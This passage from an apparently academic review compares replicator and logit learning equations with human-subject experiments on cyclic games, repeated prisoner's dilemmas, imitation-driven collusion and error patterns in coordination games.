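These results also imply that many players carried their choices over from round to round, or learned gradually from past payoffs. If everyone had chosen afresh by the logit rule in each round, a large group would have left the centre once λ times the absolute value of the eigenvalues of R(x*)B exceeded one. For a prize of w, these eigenvalues are (2 − w)/6 ± iw/(2√3), so the threshold for λ is about 2.8 for the 1.1-point prize, 1.7 for the 2-point prize and 0.8 for the 4-point prize. The game with the largest prize should then have been the first to become unstable, but the data show the opposite.

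Even with gradual revision, the logit equation makes the 1.1-point game unstable only if the precision λ is above 6.7. Multiplied by the range of payoffs, this threshold is 7.3, whereas the precision that Xu and colleagues estimated in their version of the game gives 0.4. The replicator equation requires no minimum precision for instability, and in the experimenters' simulations of reinforcement learners, play was also farthest from the centre in the 1.1-point game. The logit equation fits the results of the game with a 2-point prize better. In that game the replicator equation does not pull play back towards the centre, so chance should gradually move a small group outwards, but the distances from the centre stayed at the level expected from random choice.

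### How fast play rotates

Xu and colleagues measured rotation directly in the standard game, in which winning adds as much to the payoff as losing subtracts. They drew a line from the state with equal thirds of rock, paper and scissors to the state with half rock and half paper, and subtracted clockwise crossings from counter-clockwise ones. After 300 rounds, the 12 groups averaged 8.5 net laps, or 0.029 a round. The rotation was so slow that the average across groups did not differ significantly from zero until about round 150, which may be why shorter experiments with random pairing had missed it.

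Three of the 12 groups finished with a net rotation in the wrong direction, by 1, 4.5 and 5 laps. Chance explains only some of this. If people chose independently in every round, a group's final lap count would have a standard deviation of about five, and with a true average of 8.5 laps, roughly one group in 25 would finish below zero. The actual standard deviation was about nine laps. The groups must therefore have differed in how they played, and the fitted λ of 0.20 describes an average that may fit few of them individually.

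Rotation also sped up as people gained experience. The groups averaged 1.1 laps in the first hundred rounds, 3.1 in the second and 4.3 in the third. Under the earlier approximation of λ/(4√3) laps a round, the precision λ would have to rise from about 0.08 to 0.22 and then to 0.30 to match these averages. Xu and colleagues conclude that cycles persist when people must move simultaneously, and their data support this at least up to 300 rounds.

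The value of 0.20 depends on the assumption that everyone makes a new choice in every round. If half the players repeated their last choice each round, the group would cycle more slowly at any given precision, and λ would have to be about 0.52 to match the observed frequency. The replicator equation can also match that frequency. When the three choices are almost equally common, its cycles take 10.9 units of time, so it predicts 0.029 cycles per round if each round lasts 0.32 units. One frequency from one game therefore cannot distinguish between the two equations.

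Other features of the data give the fitted model little support. Its λ is so low that predicted behaviour is close to random. Even after a round in which all six people played rock, the model predicts that each would choose paper with a probability of only 0.40, rock with 0.33 and scissors with 0.27. It also assumes that players had information about the whole group, which they did not. Nor does it account for the preference for rock, which made up more than a third of choices in 11 of the 12 groups, since the logit model predicts a share of exactly a third at every λ.

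Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura ran 12 variations on matching pennies, each with two strategies per player. Their 864 subjects formed 108 groups, each with four people in one role and four in the other, and played 200 rounds against random opponents from the other side. Xu, Wang and Wang (2014), in *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2 × 2 games*, counted the cycles in these games and compared them with two versions of the replicator equation, the ordinary one and Maynard Smith's payoff-adjusted form.

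Play rotated in the predicted direction in all 12 games, though not significantly in one of them. The average radius of the cycles did not change between the first and second hundred rounds. The table pairs each of the six constant-sum games with the other game that has the same equilibrium.

| Equilibrium shares in the two roles | Ordinary replicator equation, laps per unit of time | Observed laps per round, constant-sum game | Observed laps per round, paired game |
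|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 and 0.09 | 0.145 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| 0.91 and 0.27 | 0.224 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 0.73 and 0.18 | 0.301 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| 0.82 and 0.36 | 0.325 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| 0.73 and 0.36 | 0.375 | 0.041 | 0.060 |
| 0.64 and 0.46 | 0.419 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

Games predicted to rotate faster generally did. When Xu and colleagues regressed the observed frequencies on the predicted ones, the slope was 0.157 for the ordinary equation and 0.519 for the adjusted one. They were puzzled that both slopes were so far below one. The ordinary equation's unit of time is arbitrary, so its low slope means only that a round lasts 0.157 units and does not count against the equation. But changing the unit of time cannot explain a nonzero intercept. The intercept is −0.018 laps per round for the ordinary equation (p = 0.056) and almost zero for the adjusted one, which slightly favours the adjusted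 form.

Another of their puzzles has a simple answer. They found that the distance of the equilibrium from an even split predicts the frequencies about as well as the equations do, and they could not say why. In all 12 games, a player's payoff advantage from one strategy over the other changes by exactly 11 points as the opposing side moves from all playing one strategy to all playing the other. If x and y are the equilibrium shares in the two roles, the ordinary replicator frequency is therefore

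11√(x(1 − x)y(1 − y)) / 2π.

With the 11 fixed, the frequency depends only on where the equilibrium lies, and it is highest at an even split. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the equation from anything else that makes cycles rarer when the equilibrium is near an edge. The counting method alone might make them appear rarer, because its line from the equilibrium to an edge is very short when the two are close. Games with the same equilibrium but different stakes would test the equation better.

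The paired games could in principle distinguish between the two replicator equations. The two games in each pair differ only by a bonus that depends on the opponent's choice. The bonus has no effect in the ordinary equation, but the adjusted equation predicts rotation about 10 per cent slower on average in the games with the bonus. Observed rotation averaged 0.029 laps a round without the bonus and 0.030 with it, but the measurements are too imprecise to detect a 10 per cent difference.

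Xu and colleagues did not test the logit equation, and a calculation suggests that these frequencies would not have distinguished it from the replicator equation. If play stays near the Nash equilibrium and everyone chooses afresh in each round, the logit frequency is about (π/2)λ times the replicator frequency. The two equations therefore put the games in the same order, and the slope of 0.157 corresponds to a λ of about 0.10. But players this imprecise would not stay near the Nash equilibrium. In the first game, the Nash equilibrium shares are 0.09 and 0.91, while the logit equilibrium shares at λ = 0.10 are 0.37 and 0.42. A higher λ would bring play closer to the Nash equilibrium, but people would then have to repeat their previous choices often enough to keep the rotation slow.

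### The shape of the rotation

With four or more strategies, a cycle has a shape as well as a speed. Near a mixed equilibrium, a complex eigenvector of the linearized equation gives each strategy's share an amplitude and a phase, which say how widely the share swings and when it peaks relative to the others. Plotting the share of strategy m against the share of strategy n gives an ellipse. If the eigenvector has the entries ηₘ and ηₙ, the signed area of this ellipse is

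π |ηₘ| |ηₙ| sin(φₘ − φₙ),

where φ is the phase. This quantity is called an eigencycle. Its sign gives the direction of rotation, and it is zero if the two shares rise and fall together. A game with four strategies has six pairs and therefore six eigencycles. Researchers compare them with the average angular momentum of recorded play in each pair's plane.

Earlier researchers had found that this method closely matched old data from Barry O'Neill's 1987 game, in which two players each have four strategies. In *Theory and Experiment of Dynamic Structure in Four-strategy Game* (2022), Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran a new experiment to test whether that match was a coincidence. In their game, strategies 2, 3 and 4 each earn 1 against the strategy numbered one lower, strategy 1 earns *a* against strategy 4, and all other payoffs are zero. Sixteen groups of six played 1,000 rounds with random partners,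 eight groups with *a* = 1/4 and eight with *a* = 4.

| Pair of strategies | Replicator eigencycle, a = 1/4 | Observed rotation × 1,000, a = 1/4 | Replicator eigencycle, a = 4 | Observed rotation × 1,000, a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.47 | 4.6 | 0.87 | 7.0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.28 | 2.1 | −0.52 | −2.4 |
| 1 and 4 | −0.75 | −6.7 | −0.35 | −4.7 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.47 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 7.6 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
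| 3 and 4 | 0.75 | 6.3 | 0.35 | 5.3 |

The correlation between prediction and observation is 0.997 for a = 1/4 and 0.953 for a = 4. The rotation for the pair of strategies 1 and 3 reverses when a changes, as the equation predicts. A general habit of moving through the list of strategies in order would not produce this reversal.

The correlations still overstate the evidence. Because the four shares always sum to one, the rotations involving any one strategy must sum to zero, and only three of the six pairwise rotations can vary independently. Wang and colleagues test three relations that should hold for every a: pair 2–4 has no rotation, pairs 1–2 and 2–3 rotate equally, and pairs 1–4 and 3–4 rotate by equal and opposite amounts. The second and third relations follow from the first, so together the three count as one successful prediction.

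The measure also barely distinguishes the replicator equation from the logit equation. As shown earlier, the logit equation's linear form is a[λR(x̂)B − I]. Multiplying R(x̂)B by λ and subtracting I changes its eigenvalues but not its eigenvectors. The two equations therefore predict the same eigencycles whenever they have the same rest point, even if one predicts lasting cycles and the other predicts that cycles fade.

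Wang and colleagues computed the logit eigencycles at three noise levels. At a noise level of 0.001, the correlations with human play are 0.997 and 0.953, the same as for the replicator equation. At a noise level of 300, where the model predicts almost completely random choices, the correlations are still 0.953 and 0.954. The clearest difference is in the plane of strategies 2 and 4, where the model at the 300 level predicts clockwise rotation for a = 1/4 and counter-clockwise rotation for a = 4. The observed rotation was close to zero and had the opposite sign in both cases, which is mild evidence against extreme noise.

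The players received between 25 and 275 yuan according to their rank in the group, so their earnings depended on scoring more than the others. The equations use the points as payoffs, but rank-based pay could also make a strategy attractive because it keeps an opponent's score low. This may be one reason why the average shares of the four strategies departed from the predicted equilibrium, a departure that Wang and colleagues describe as a puzzle.

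Wang, Yao and Wang (2022), in *Eigen mode selection in human subject game experiment*, used a game with five strategies and two possible patterns of rotation. With the strategies arranged in a circle, the shares of neighbouring strategies peak a fifth of a cycle apart in the first pattern and two-fifths apart in the second. Each strategy's equilibrium share is one-fifth at every value of a payoff parameter a, but the speeds of the two patterns depend on a. Up to sign, the imaginary parts of the replicator eigenvalues are 0.380a + 0.235 for the first pattern and 0.235a − 0.380 for the second.

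The first pattern should therefore vanish at a = −0.618 and the second at a = 1.618. Groups of six played 600 rounds at each of five values of a. At 1.618, the observed rotation correlated at 0.98 with the first pattern and 0.23 with the second. At −0.618, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.84, and only the second was significant. Total rotation was greatest at a = 4.236, where the first pattern has its largest eigenvalue, and smallest at a = 0.234, where both eigenvalues are small.

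The predictions failed where the two eigenvalues are equal in size. Wang and colleagues expected both patterns to contribute equally there, but the correlations were 0.91 and 0.33 at a = 0.234, and −0.46 and 0.85 at a = −4.236. A rough estimate of how strongly short-sighted players would respond to payoffs came closer, giving 0.83 and 0.59 in the first case and −0.45 and 0.87 in the second. Eigenvalues seem to show which patterns are possible, but the mixture also depends on how people respond. The two patterns cannot distinguish the replicator equation from the logit equation in this game, because equal fifths is also the logit equilibrium at every λ, so the eigenvectors are identical.

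## Games played repeatedly with the same partner

The replicator and logit equations both assume that players consider only immediate payoffs, which is hard to justify when the partner is fixed. The partner can reward or punish a choice in later rounds, so the strategy that earns the most now may not earn the most over the whole game. The prisoner's dilemma is the clearest test because both equations predict little cooperation in it.

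### Defection when only current payoffs count

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) used a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 10 each and two defectors earn y each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns x and the cooperator earns nothing. Friedman and Oprea set x at 14 or 18 and y at 4 or 8.

When x is 14 and y is 4, defecting earns 4 more than cooperating whatever the partner does. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks in proportion to e^(−4t). If half of a group cooperates at the start, 1.8 per cent of it cooperates after one unit of time and 0.03 per cent after two. The logit equation settles at a cooperating share of 1/(1 + e^(4λ)), which is 27 per cent at λ = 0.25, 12 per cent at λ = 0.5 and 1.8 per cent at λ = 1. No value of λ raises this share above one-half, because defecting always earns more. If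 partners choose independently, both cooperate at most a quarter of the time.

### Cooperation when partners can react

Friedman and Oprea's subjects played 32 periods of 60 seconds each, drawing a new partner for each period. In the continuous treatment, they could switch at any moment and saw their partner's current choice. Another treatment divided the 60 seconds into eight rounds. In the one-shot treatment, players saw their partner's choice only at the end, and only the final choices counted. The software chose everyone's first action at random. The table gives the median percentage of time that both partners cooperated in periods 13 to 32. The last two columns come from a formula explained below.

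| x | y | One-shot | Eight rounds | Continuous | Formula, eight rounds | Formula, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0 | 75.0 | 93.1 | 58.8 | 96.7 |
| 18 | 4 | 0 | 50.0 | 89.0 | 47.0 | 95.8 |
| 14 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 90.5 | 0 | 90.1 |
| 18 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 81.1 | 0 | 87.3 |

The one-shot results fit the replicator equation, and they fit the logit equation if λ is fairly high. The continuous results fit neither equation at any parameter value. Both equations even predict the wrong direction for the effect, because in them letting people revise more often only makes them defect sooner.

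The difference comes from how quickly the partner reacts. Suppose x is 18, y is 4, and one partner defects halfway through a continuous period. Partners typically responded after 0.62 seconds, about a hundredth of the period, so the defector gains about 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 points before the response and then loses about 6 × 0.49 = 2.9 points if both defect until the end. With eight rounds, the defector keeps the advantage for a whole round, which gains 1 point, and then loses only 2.25. Defection therefore becomes worthwhile much earlier in the period when there are only eight rounds.

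In the continuous treatment, 95 per cent of pairs that did not start in mutual cooperation reached it, typically within three seconds. When a player defected before the last ten seconds, the pair returned to mutual cooperation 85 per cent of the time. Cooperation mostly lasted until the final few seconds.

Friedman and Oprea modelled players who cooperate until a planned stopping time, unless their partner defects first, and who tolerate small losses from not stopping at the best moment. If τ is the reaction delay as a fraction of the period, and stopping times are spread evenly over the last part of the period, the median share of mutual cooperation is

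1 − √2 xτ/(10 − y).

They built this model after seeing the results in the table, then tested it in new sessions with x = 18 and y = 4, dividing the period into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 rounds. Cooperation did not become established with 2 or 4 rounds. As the rounds became shorter, it rose almost in line with the formula, and with 60 rounds it approached the level seen in continuous time.

Experience can erode cooperation when people know which round is the last. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that in ordinary prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds, the first defection came in earlier rounds as people played more of these games.

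### Applying the equations to whole-game strategies

The equations can still apply if a "strategy" means a plan for a whole repeated game. This suits experiments in which people play one repeated game with a partner and then draw another partner from the group. They may look ahead within each game, but because the next partner comes from an anonymous pool, they may plausibly be myopic across games.

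Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran an experiment of this kind with 266 students in 18 sessions. After each round, the game continued with probability δ, which was either 1/2 or 3/4. A cooperator earned R (32, 40 or 48 points) against another cooperator and 12 against a defector. A defector earned 50 against a cooperator and 25 against another defector. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games.

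The two plans compared here are "always defect" and "grim", under which a player cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game. With δ = 3/4, a game lasts four rounds on average, so with R = 40 the expected totals are as follows.

| Own plan | Partner plays grim | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim** | 4 × 40 = 160 | 12 + 3 × 25 = 87 |
| **Always defect** | 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 | 4 × 25 = 100 |

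In a single round, defecting is better against either choice. Over the whole game, grim is the better reply to grim, and always defecting is the better reply to itself. The dilemma has become a coordination game. If a share p of the group plays grim, the replicator equation is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(48p − 13).

Grim spreads if p starts above 13/48, or 27 per cent, and dies out if p starts below it.

Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last choice, has the same payoffs as grim in this table. If it joins the group, the ratio of tit-for-tat to grim stays constant under the replicator equation, and the 27 per cent threshold applies to their combined share.

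As in the earlier coordination game, the logit equation has a threshold only when players are precise enough, here when λ is above about 0.27 per point. Less precise players end up mostly choosing grim from any starting point, because random choice alone would give grim a share of one-half, well above 27 per cent. In games where the threshold is above one-half, imprecise players end up mostly defecting.

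Dal Bó and Fréchette calculated the threshold for all six versions. The table compares it with the percentage of players who cooperated in the first round of a game, a rough measure of how many were using a cooperative plan.

| δ | R | Threshold, per cent | First game, per cent | All games, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | None, grim never pays | 34 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72 | 54 | 19 |
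| 1/2 | 48 | 38 | 57 | 39 |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81 | 34 | 26 |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27 | 37 | 61 |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16 | 57 | 85 |

The starting share and the threshold together predict the direction of change in five of the six versions. At δ = 3/4 and R = 40, for instance, fewer than half the players cooperated at first, but their share was above the threshold, and cooperation spread. The exception is δ = 1/2 and R = 48, where the starting share was well above the threshold but cooperation did not grow.

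### Learning models for repeated dilemmas

Dal Bó and Fréchette also fitted a belief-learning model in which each person chooses between two plans, always defecting and tit-for-tat. Players use their partners' first-round choices to update their beliefs about how common each plan is, and then choose by the logit rule. The model is roughly the logit equation applied to plans for the whole game, with separate parameters for each person. In simulated sessions, cooperation differed from the observed levels by about 5 per cent on average. The model also reproduced the exceptional case, with cooperation staying around 40 per cent even in very long simulations.

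The simulations use parameters estimated from the same people whose choices they are compared with, which makes the fit less impressive. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder instead predicted behavior in sessions that they had left out when fitting the model. They used 161 sessions from 17 papers, with 2,612 participants.

The model has six parameters, and learning affects only the first round of each game. The log odds of cooperating in that round start from a value based on the game's payoffs and its chance of continuing. After each game, the player's total payoff is multiplied by a learning rate k, and the result is added to the log odds if the player cooperated in the first round or subtracted if the player defected. In later rounds, players follow a fixed pattern in which they almost always continue mutual cooperation, almost never leave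 mutual defection, and cooperate about 36 per cent of the time after one partner has cooperated and the other defected.

In one example, a player begins with a 43 per cent chance of cooperating. Five rounds of mutual cooperation raise this to 66 per cent. If the player instead exploits a cooperator once and both then defect for four rounds, the chance falls to 31 per cent.

This is reinforcement, but it does not lead exactly to the replicator equation. Let p be the chance of cooperating first, and let V_C and V_D be the average payoffs that follow first-round cooperation and defection. The log odds change on average by

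k[pV_C − (1 − p)V_D],

whereas the replicator equation has V_C − V_D. Both give the same direction when p is one-half. Elsewhere, the choice that a player makes more often also collects more reinforcement. The zero point of the payoffs matters too. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder set the payoff from mutual defection at zero, so a game of nothing but mutual defection teaches the player nothing.

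The reinforcement model's typical error in predicting a session's average cooperation was 11.7 percentage points. A version of Dal Bó and Fréchette's belief-learning model had an error of 13.8 points. The best machine-learning method had an error of 12.0 points, which was not significantly different from the reinforcement model's. The reinforcement model's advantage over machine learning was larger for types of game left out of the fitting, where its error was 13.3 points, compared with 15.3 for machine learning.

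Their simulations suggest why the treatment with δ = 1/2 and R = 48 was an exception. After 10,000 games, 90 per cent of simulated groups of 14 had cooperation rates between 0 and 79 per cent. Groups with the same learning rule can reach very different cooperation rates because of chance differences in their early partners and game lengths, so the average of Dal Bó and Fréchette's three sessions is a poor test of the threshold.

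If a model assumes that players choose among plans for the whole game, its predictions also depend on which plans the researcher includes. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that always defecting and tit-for-tat account for 80 per cent of experienced play, but Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predict play better with partly random responses than with fixed plans. In a review of dilemma experiments, Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) conclude that theoretical models are good at describing when people cooperate, but that it is hard to use them to predict which strategies people use in games with no fixed end.

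### Fixed pairs in games with cycles

Playing with a fixed partner may matter less when players cannot see how to help each other. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, Engle-Warnick and Hopkins (2006) had 128 people play 100 rounds of a three-strategy game, each with the same partner. Players saw their partner's past choices but not their partner's payoffs, which made it hard to coordinate on a pattern of play that benefited both.

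The best replies go round in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the stable game, the players' interests are opposed and the payoffs become zero-sum after rescaling, so, as in matching pennies, only the logit equation predicts that play settles. In the unstable game, both players have this payoff matrix:

| Own choice | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 108 | 324 |
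| **2** | 432 | 0 | 108 |
| **3** | 108 | 405 | 0 |

At the game's mixed equilibrium, R(x*)B has the eigenvalues −81 ± 78i, so the equilibrium would attract play within a single group. With two separate players, as with two groups, the negatives of these values, 81 ± 78i, are also eigenvalues, so the equilibrium is unstable under the replicator equation. Under the logit equation, it is unstable when λ exceeds roughly 1/81, or 0.012. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins calculate the threshold as 0.0125, or about 0.007 in a high-pay version with all payoffs multiplied by 16/9. Estimates of λ from an earlier experiment, converted to the same units, range from 0.01 to 0.021, so the equilibrium should have been clearly unstable in the high-pay version.

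Average play in the unstable game stayed close to the Nash equilibrium. With low pay it was 29, 36 and 35 per cent, compared with 28, 33 and 39 per cent in equilibrium. Play could still have been unstable, because when players give more weight to recent rounds, average play converges even if their choice probabilities keep cycling. For very precise players with long memories, it converges to the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP), which is 29.5, 34.4 and 36.1 per cent. The logit equilibrium at λ = 0.0125 is almost identical to the TASP, so we cannot tell from averages whether play is cycling or has settled.

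Cycles would appear instead in how players respond to each other. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins compared how often people chose each strategy overall with how often they chose it when it was the best reply to their partner's last choice. In the unstable game, the best-reply rate exceeded the overall rate by an average of 11 percentage points at both pay levels. In the stable game, the gap was 7 points for one role and 14 for the other with low pay, and 15 and 17 with high pay. Best-reply cycles were therefore at least as strong in the stable game, where learning should have ended them.

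Changes over time fit the theory slightly better. With high pay, the correlation between partners' choices grew from the first 50 rounds to the last 50 in the unstable game and weakened in the stable one. But Engle-Warnick and Hopkins found no clear overall difference between the games, and they attribute the results to noisy choice and short memories. Cason and colleagues regard fixed pairs as more relevant to repeated-game theory than to evolutionary theory. Still, these partners showed little sign of collusion, although in the low-pay unstable game they could have averaged 270 points each by alternating between 432 and 108, compared with 163 in equilibrium.

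### From copying to collusion

People can learn to collude without knowing the payoffs in advance, given enough time. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015), in *From imitation to collusion*, studied markets with two or three firms over 1,200 periods. Subjects chose how much to produce without knowing how profits depended on output, but after each period they saw every firm's quantity and profit.

Each period lasted four seconds. The price was 120 divided by total output, and each unit cost 10 to make. A firm's payoff was its profit plus 10.

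| Outcome with two firms | Output per firm | Payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest joint profit | 0.1 | 69 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 40 |
| Price equal to cost | 6 | 10 |

Copying and reinforcement can both be used to derive the replicator equation, but they lead to different outcomes in this market. Suppose both firms produce 3, and one raises its output to 4. Its payoff falls from 40 to 38.6, but its rival's falls further, to 31.4. A rival who copies the more profitable firm also moves to 4, and both then earn 30. Continued copying pushes output towards 6. The replicator derivation omits this effect because it assumes a group so large that one person's switch barely changes anyone else's payoff. Friedman and colleagues note that reinforcement and best response lead instead to the Nash output of 3.

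Output rose to highly competitive levels within 50 periods, as copying predicts and as shorter experiments had found. After about 100 periods it began to fall, and it did not pause at the Nash level. It approached the joint-profit level in markets with two firms and fell far below the Nash level in markets with three. An experiment that stopped at 50 periods would have supported the copying model and missed its failure soon afterwards.

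Friedman and colleagues' fitted models suggest that subjects stopped copying the most profitable firm and instead matched the other firms' output. Subjects also seem to have kept changing output in the same direction if the last change had raised profit, and reversed direction if it had lowered profit. Matching punishes a firm that expands and rewards one that cuts back, so cooperation can emerge even though subjects never learned their best replies.

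The result may depend on having very few firms. FORRT's *From imitation to collusion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2016 experiment by Oechssler and colleagues that found the same pattern with two firms, but no groups that became permanently collusive with four.

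## How individual players switch

Researchers cannot infer how individuals decide from the group's path alone, because the flow equation depends only on the difference between the inflow to a strategy and the outflow from it. In a hawk-dove game with 40 per cent hawks, pairwise proportional imitation makes doves switch to hawk at a rate of 0.576, and no hawks switch to dove. Under a second rule, people give up their strategy at a rate of 15 minus its payoff, then copy someone at random regardless of that person's payoff. Doves earn 6.6, so they give up at a rate of 8.4, and 40 per cent of them copy a hawk. The flow to hawk is 0.6 × 8.4 × 0.4 = 2.016. Hawks earn 9, so the flow to dove is 0.4 × 6 × 0.6 = 1.44. The difference is again 0.576, and the two rules agree at every other share of hawks because both produce the replicator equation. But under the second rule, 42 per cent of switches are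 to the lower-payoff strategy. Researchers therefore need records of individual choices to distinguish such rules, such as the switches to the worse target that Stephenson counted.

### Copying better-paid neighbours

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) tested whether people copy one another's strategies. They had 400 students play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16 for 25 rounds. The software placed each group on a four-by-four grid with joined edges, so everyone had four neighbours, and each player made one choice against all four. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator nothing. Players could compare their earnings with their neighbours'. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten the software reshuffled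 them every round.

The simplest copying rule is to adopt the choice of whoever did best, counting oneself. In the groups with fixed neighbours, this rule matched 62 per cent of choices at first. The unmatched share shrank by about 4 per cent a round, from 38 per cent of choices to about 15 per cent. These figures overstate how well the rule explains behaviour, because with two options a random choice matches it half the time. If all the unmatched choices were random, then about three-quarters of early choices and 30 per cent of late ones were random, including some that matched the rule. Simulated groups that mixed copying with random choice in these proportions cooperated about as often as the real groups.

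When all four neighbours had made the same choice as a player, leaving no one to copy, 28 per cent of cooperators and 25 per cent of defectors still switched. The first figure comes from only 45 cases, the second from 1,400. If players only copied others, none of them would have switched, which is also why an unused strategy stays unused under the replicator equation. Spontaneous switching at these rates would bring a missing strategy back within a round or two, and on its own would keep about 47 per cent of a group cooperating. Cooperators made 27 per cent of the decisions, so something else was moving players towards defection.

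Payoffs had some influence. Traulsen and colleagues compared each player with the best-paid neighbour who had chosen differently, and fitted the chance of switching to an S-shaped curve,

p = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the neighbour's earnings minus the player's own. The estimate of β was 1.20, with an error of 0.25. If payoffs are in euros, a player adopts the choice of a neighbour who earned €1 more 77 per cent of the time, and of one who earned €1 less 23 per cent of the time.

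This curve does little damage to the replicator derivation. If people applied it to a randomly chosen member of a large group, the flow from strategy j to strategy i minus the flow back would be

xᵢxⱼ tanh(β(uᵢ − uⱼ)/2).

For small payoff gaps this is close to xᵢxⱼβ(uᵢ − uⱼ)/2, which gives the replicator equation at speed β/2. At β = 1.20 and a gap of €1, the exact factor is 0.54 and the approximation is 0.60. People who sometimes copy a worse-paid neighbour can therefore still nearly follow the replicator path, if they switch only by copying.

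The curve may exaggerate how much people copied. Cooperators mostly saw defectors doing better, and defectors mostly saw cooperators doing worse, so a general drift towards defection would produce a rising curve even if nobody looked at a neighbour's earnings. Fitting the two groups separately reduces this problem. The slope is 0.67 (error 0.28) for cooperators and 0.99 (error 0.23) for defectors, so both groups still responded to the gap in earnings.

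The logit rule also fits these players poorly. Defecting earns €0.10 more against each neighbour whatever that neighbour does, so a logit player would cooperate with the same probability in every situation. If 25 per cent of defectors switch to cooperation, 75 per cent of cooperators should switch to defection, but only 28 per cent do. Logit choice can match both rates if people reconsider only about half the time and, when they do, cooperate with a probability of 0.47. Inertia would then account for most of the behaviour and the payoff difference for very little.

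### Which mistakes people make

Coordination games are better suited to testing the logit rule's main prediction, that players make a mistake less often the more it reduces their payoff. Three experiments compared each choice with the myopic best response, the option that would have earned the most against the previous round's choices.

In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) had groups of 20 choose between two actions, a and b. Everyone gained from matching more of the others, but type A players preferred to match on a and type B players on b. In *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, Mäs and Helbing (2020) arranged 20 people in a network, each with four neighbours and a favourite colour. Players earned one unit for every neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their favourite. In *Conventional contracts,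 intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues matched ten people on one side with ten on the other. Each pair chose from five possible agreements, some better for one side and some for the other, and earned nothing unless both chose the same one.

| Experiment | People | Rounds | Best responses | Effect of payoffs on errors | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Neary | 240 | 200 | 92% | Rarer when the best response pays more | Mostly towards the player's preferred action, often repeated |
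| Mäs and Helbing | 260 | 150 | 96% | Rarer when they cost more | Some players held out for their favourite colour |
| Hwang and colleagues | 100 | 200 | 93% | Rarer when the best response pays more | 83% asked for at least as much as the best response |

The high shares of best responses are weaker evidence of calculation than they seem, because once a group has settled on one action, players who repeat their last choice also make a best response.

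No experiment supports uniform errors, which would be equally likely however much payoff the player lost by making them. Under the logit rule, errors become less common as the payoff to the best response rises and more common as the payoff to the alternative rises. Lim and Neary found only the first effect in their pooled regression. The coefficient was −0.055 on the best response's payoff (p < 0.001) and −0.005 on the alternative's (p = 0.087), and no session clearly showed both effects. They conclude that the logit rule does not describe the errors.

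That conclusion is stronger than the design can support. In this game both payoffs depend only on the number of people choosing a. For a type A player whose best response is a, each extra person choosing a raises the payoff from a and lowers the payoff from b by fixed amounts, so either payoff determines the other. The regression can separate their effects only by comparing players of different types or with different best responses, and those players also differ in which action they prefer. The results also vary between sessions, and the best response's payoff had a significant negative effect in only four of the 12.

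The evidence that players err more in one direction than the other is firmer. In the first of the three versions of the game, type A players erred 2 per cent of the time when a was their best response, and type B players 21 per cent. When b was the best response, type A players erred 16 per cent of the time and type B players 9 per cent. The logit rule predicts part of this. If everyone is choosing a, a type A player loses 0.57 by switching and a type B player only 0.33. But a rough calculation at that state gives a precision λ of 6.6 for type A and 4.0 for type B, so no single value fits both types. Some players said in exit surveys that they had deviated to show others that they were unhappy with the current outcome.

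These errors had large effects on the groups. Each session moved between the basins of attraction of different equilibria at least five times in 200 rounds, and one did so 27 times. In the first version, if all type A players choose a and all type B players choose b, three type A players switching to b is enough to make b the best response for everyone.

Players in the experiment by Hwang and colleagues had four wrong options, which makes the direction of their errors easier to see. In 844 of 1,012 errors (83 per cent), players asked for at least as much as the best response would have given them. Random choice among the wrong options would have produced about 62 per cent. Logit choice does not explain the excess when the other side has settled on one agreement, because every wrong option then earns nothing and logit choice makes them all equally likely.

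Errors also depended on payoffs. On the side that gains from higher-numbered agreements, people erred 11 per cent of the time when their best response was agreement 2 and 2 per cent when it was agreement 4. On the other side, the rates were 3 per cent for agreement 2 and 11 per cent for agreement 4. Once play has settled, a player who errs loses the best response's payoff, so this pattern fits the logit rule. This also suggests why errors in coordination games can seem to depend on the best response alone. Hwang and colleagues therefore favour logit errors with a bias towards asking for more. They add that a network experiment by Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax (2016) also found that errors depended on payoffs and were made mostly by people who did badly under the current convention.

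The kind of error players make can determine which agreement a group reaches. Hwang and colleagues prove that, over a very long time, logit errors biased towards asking for more lead large groups to the agreement with equal payoffs, while uniform errors with the same bias lead to the agreement that maximizes the product of the two payoffs. Their five sessions reached three different agreements, but they were too short to test this result.

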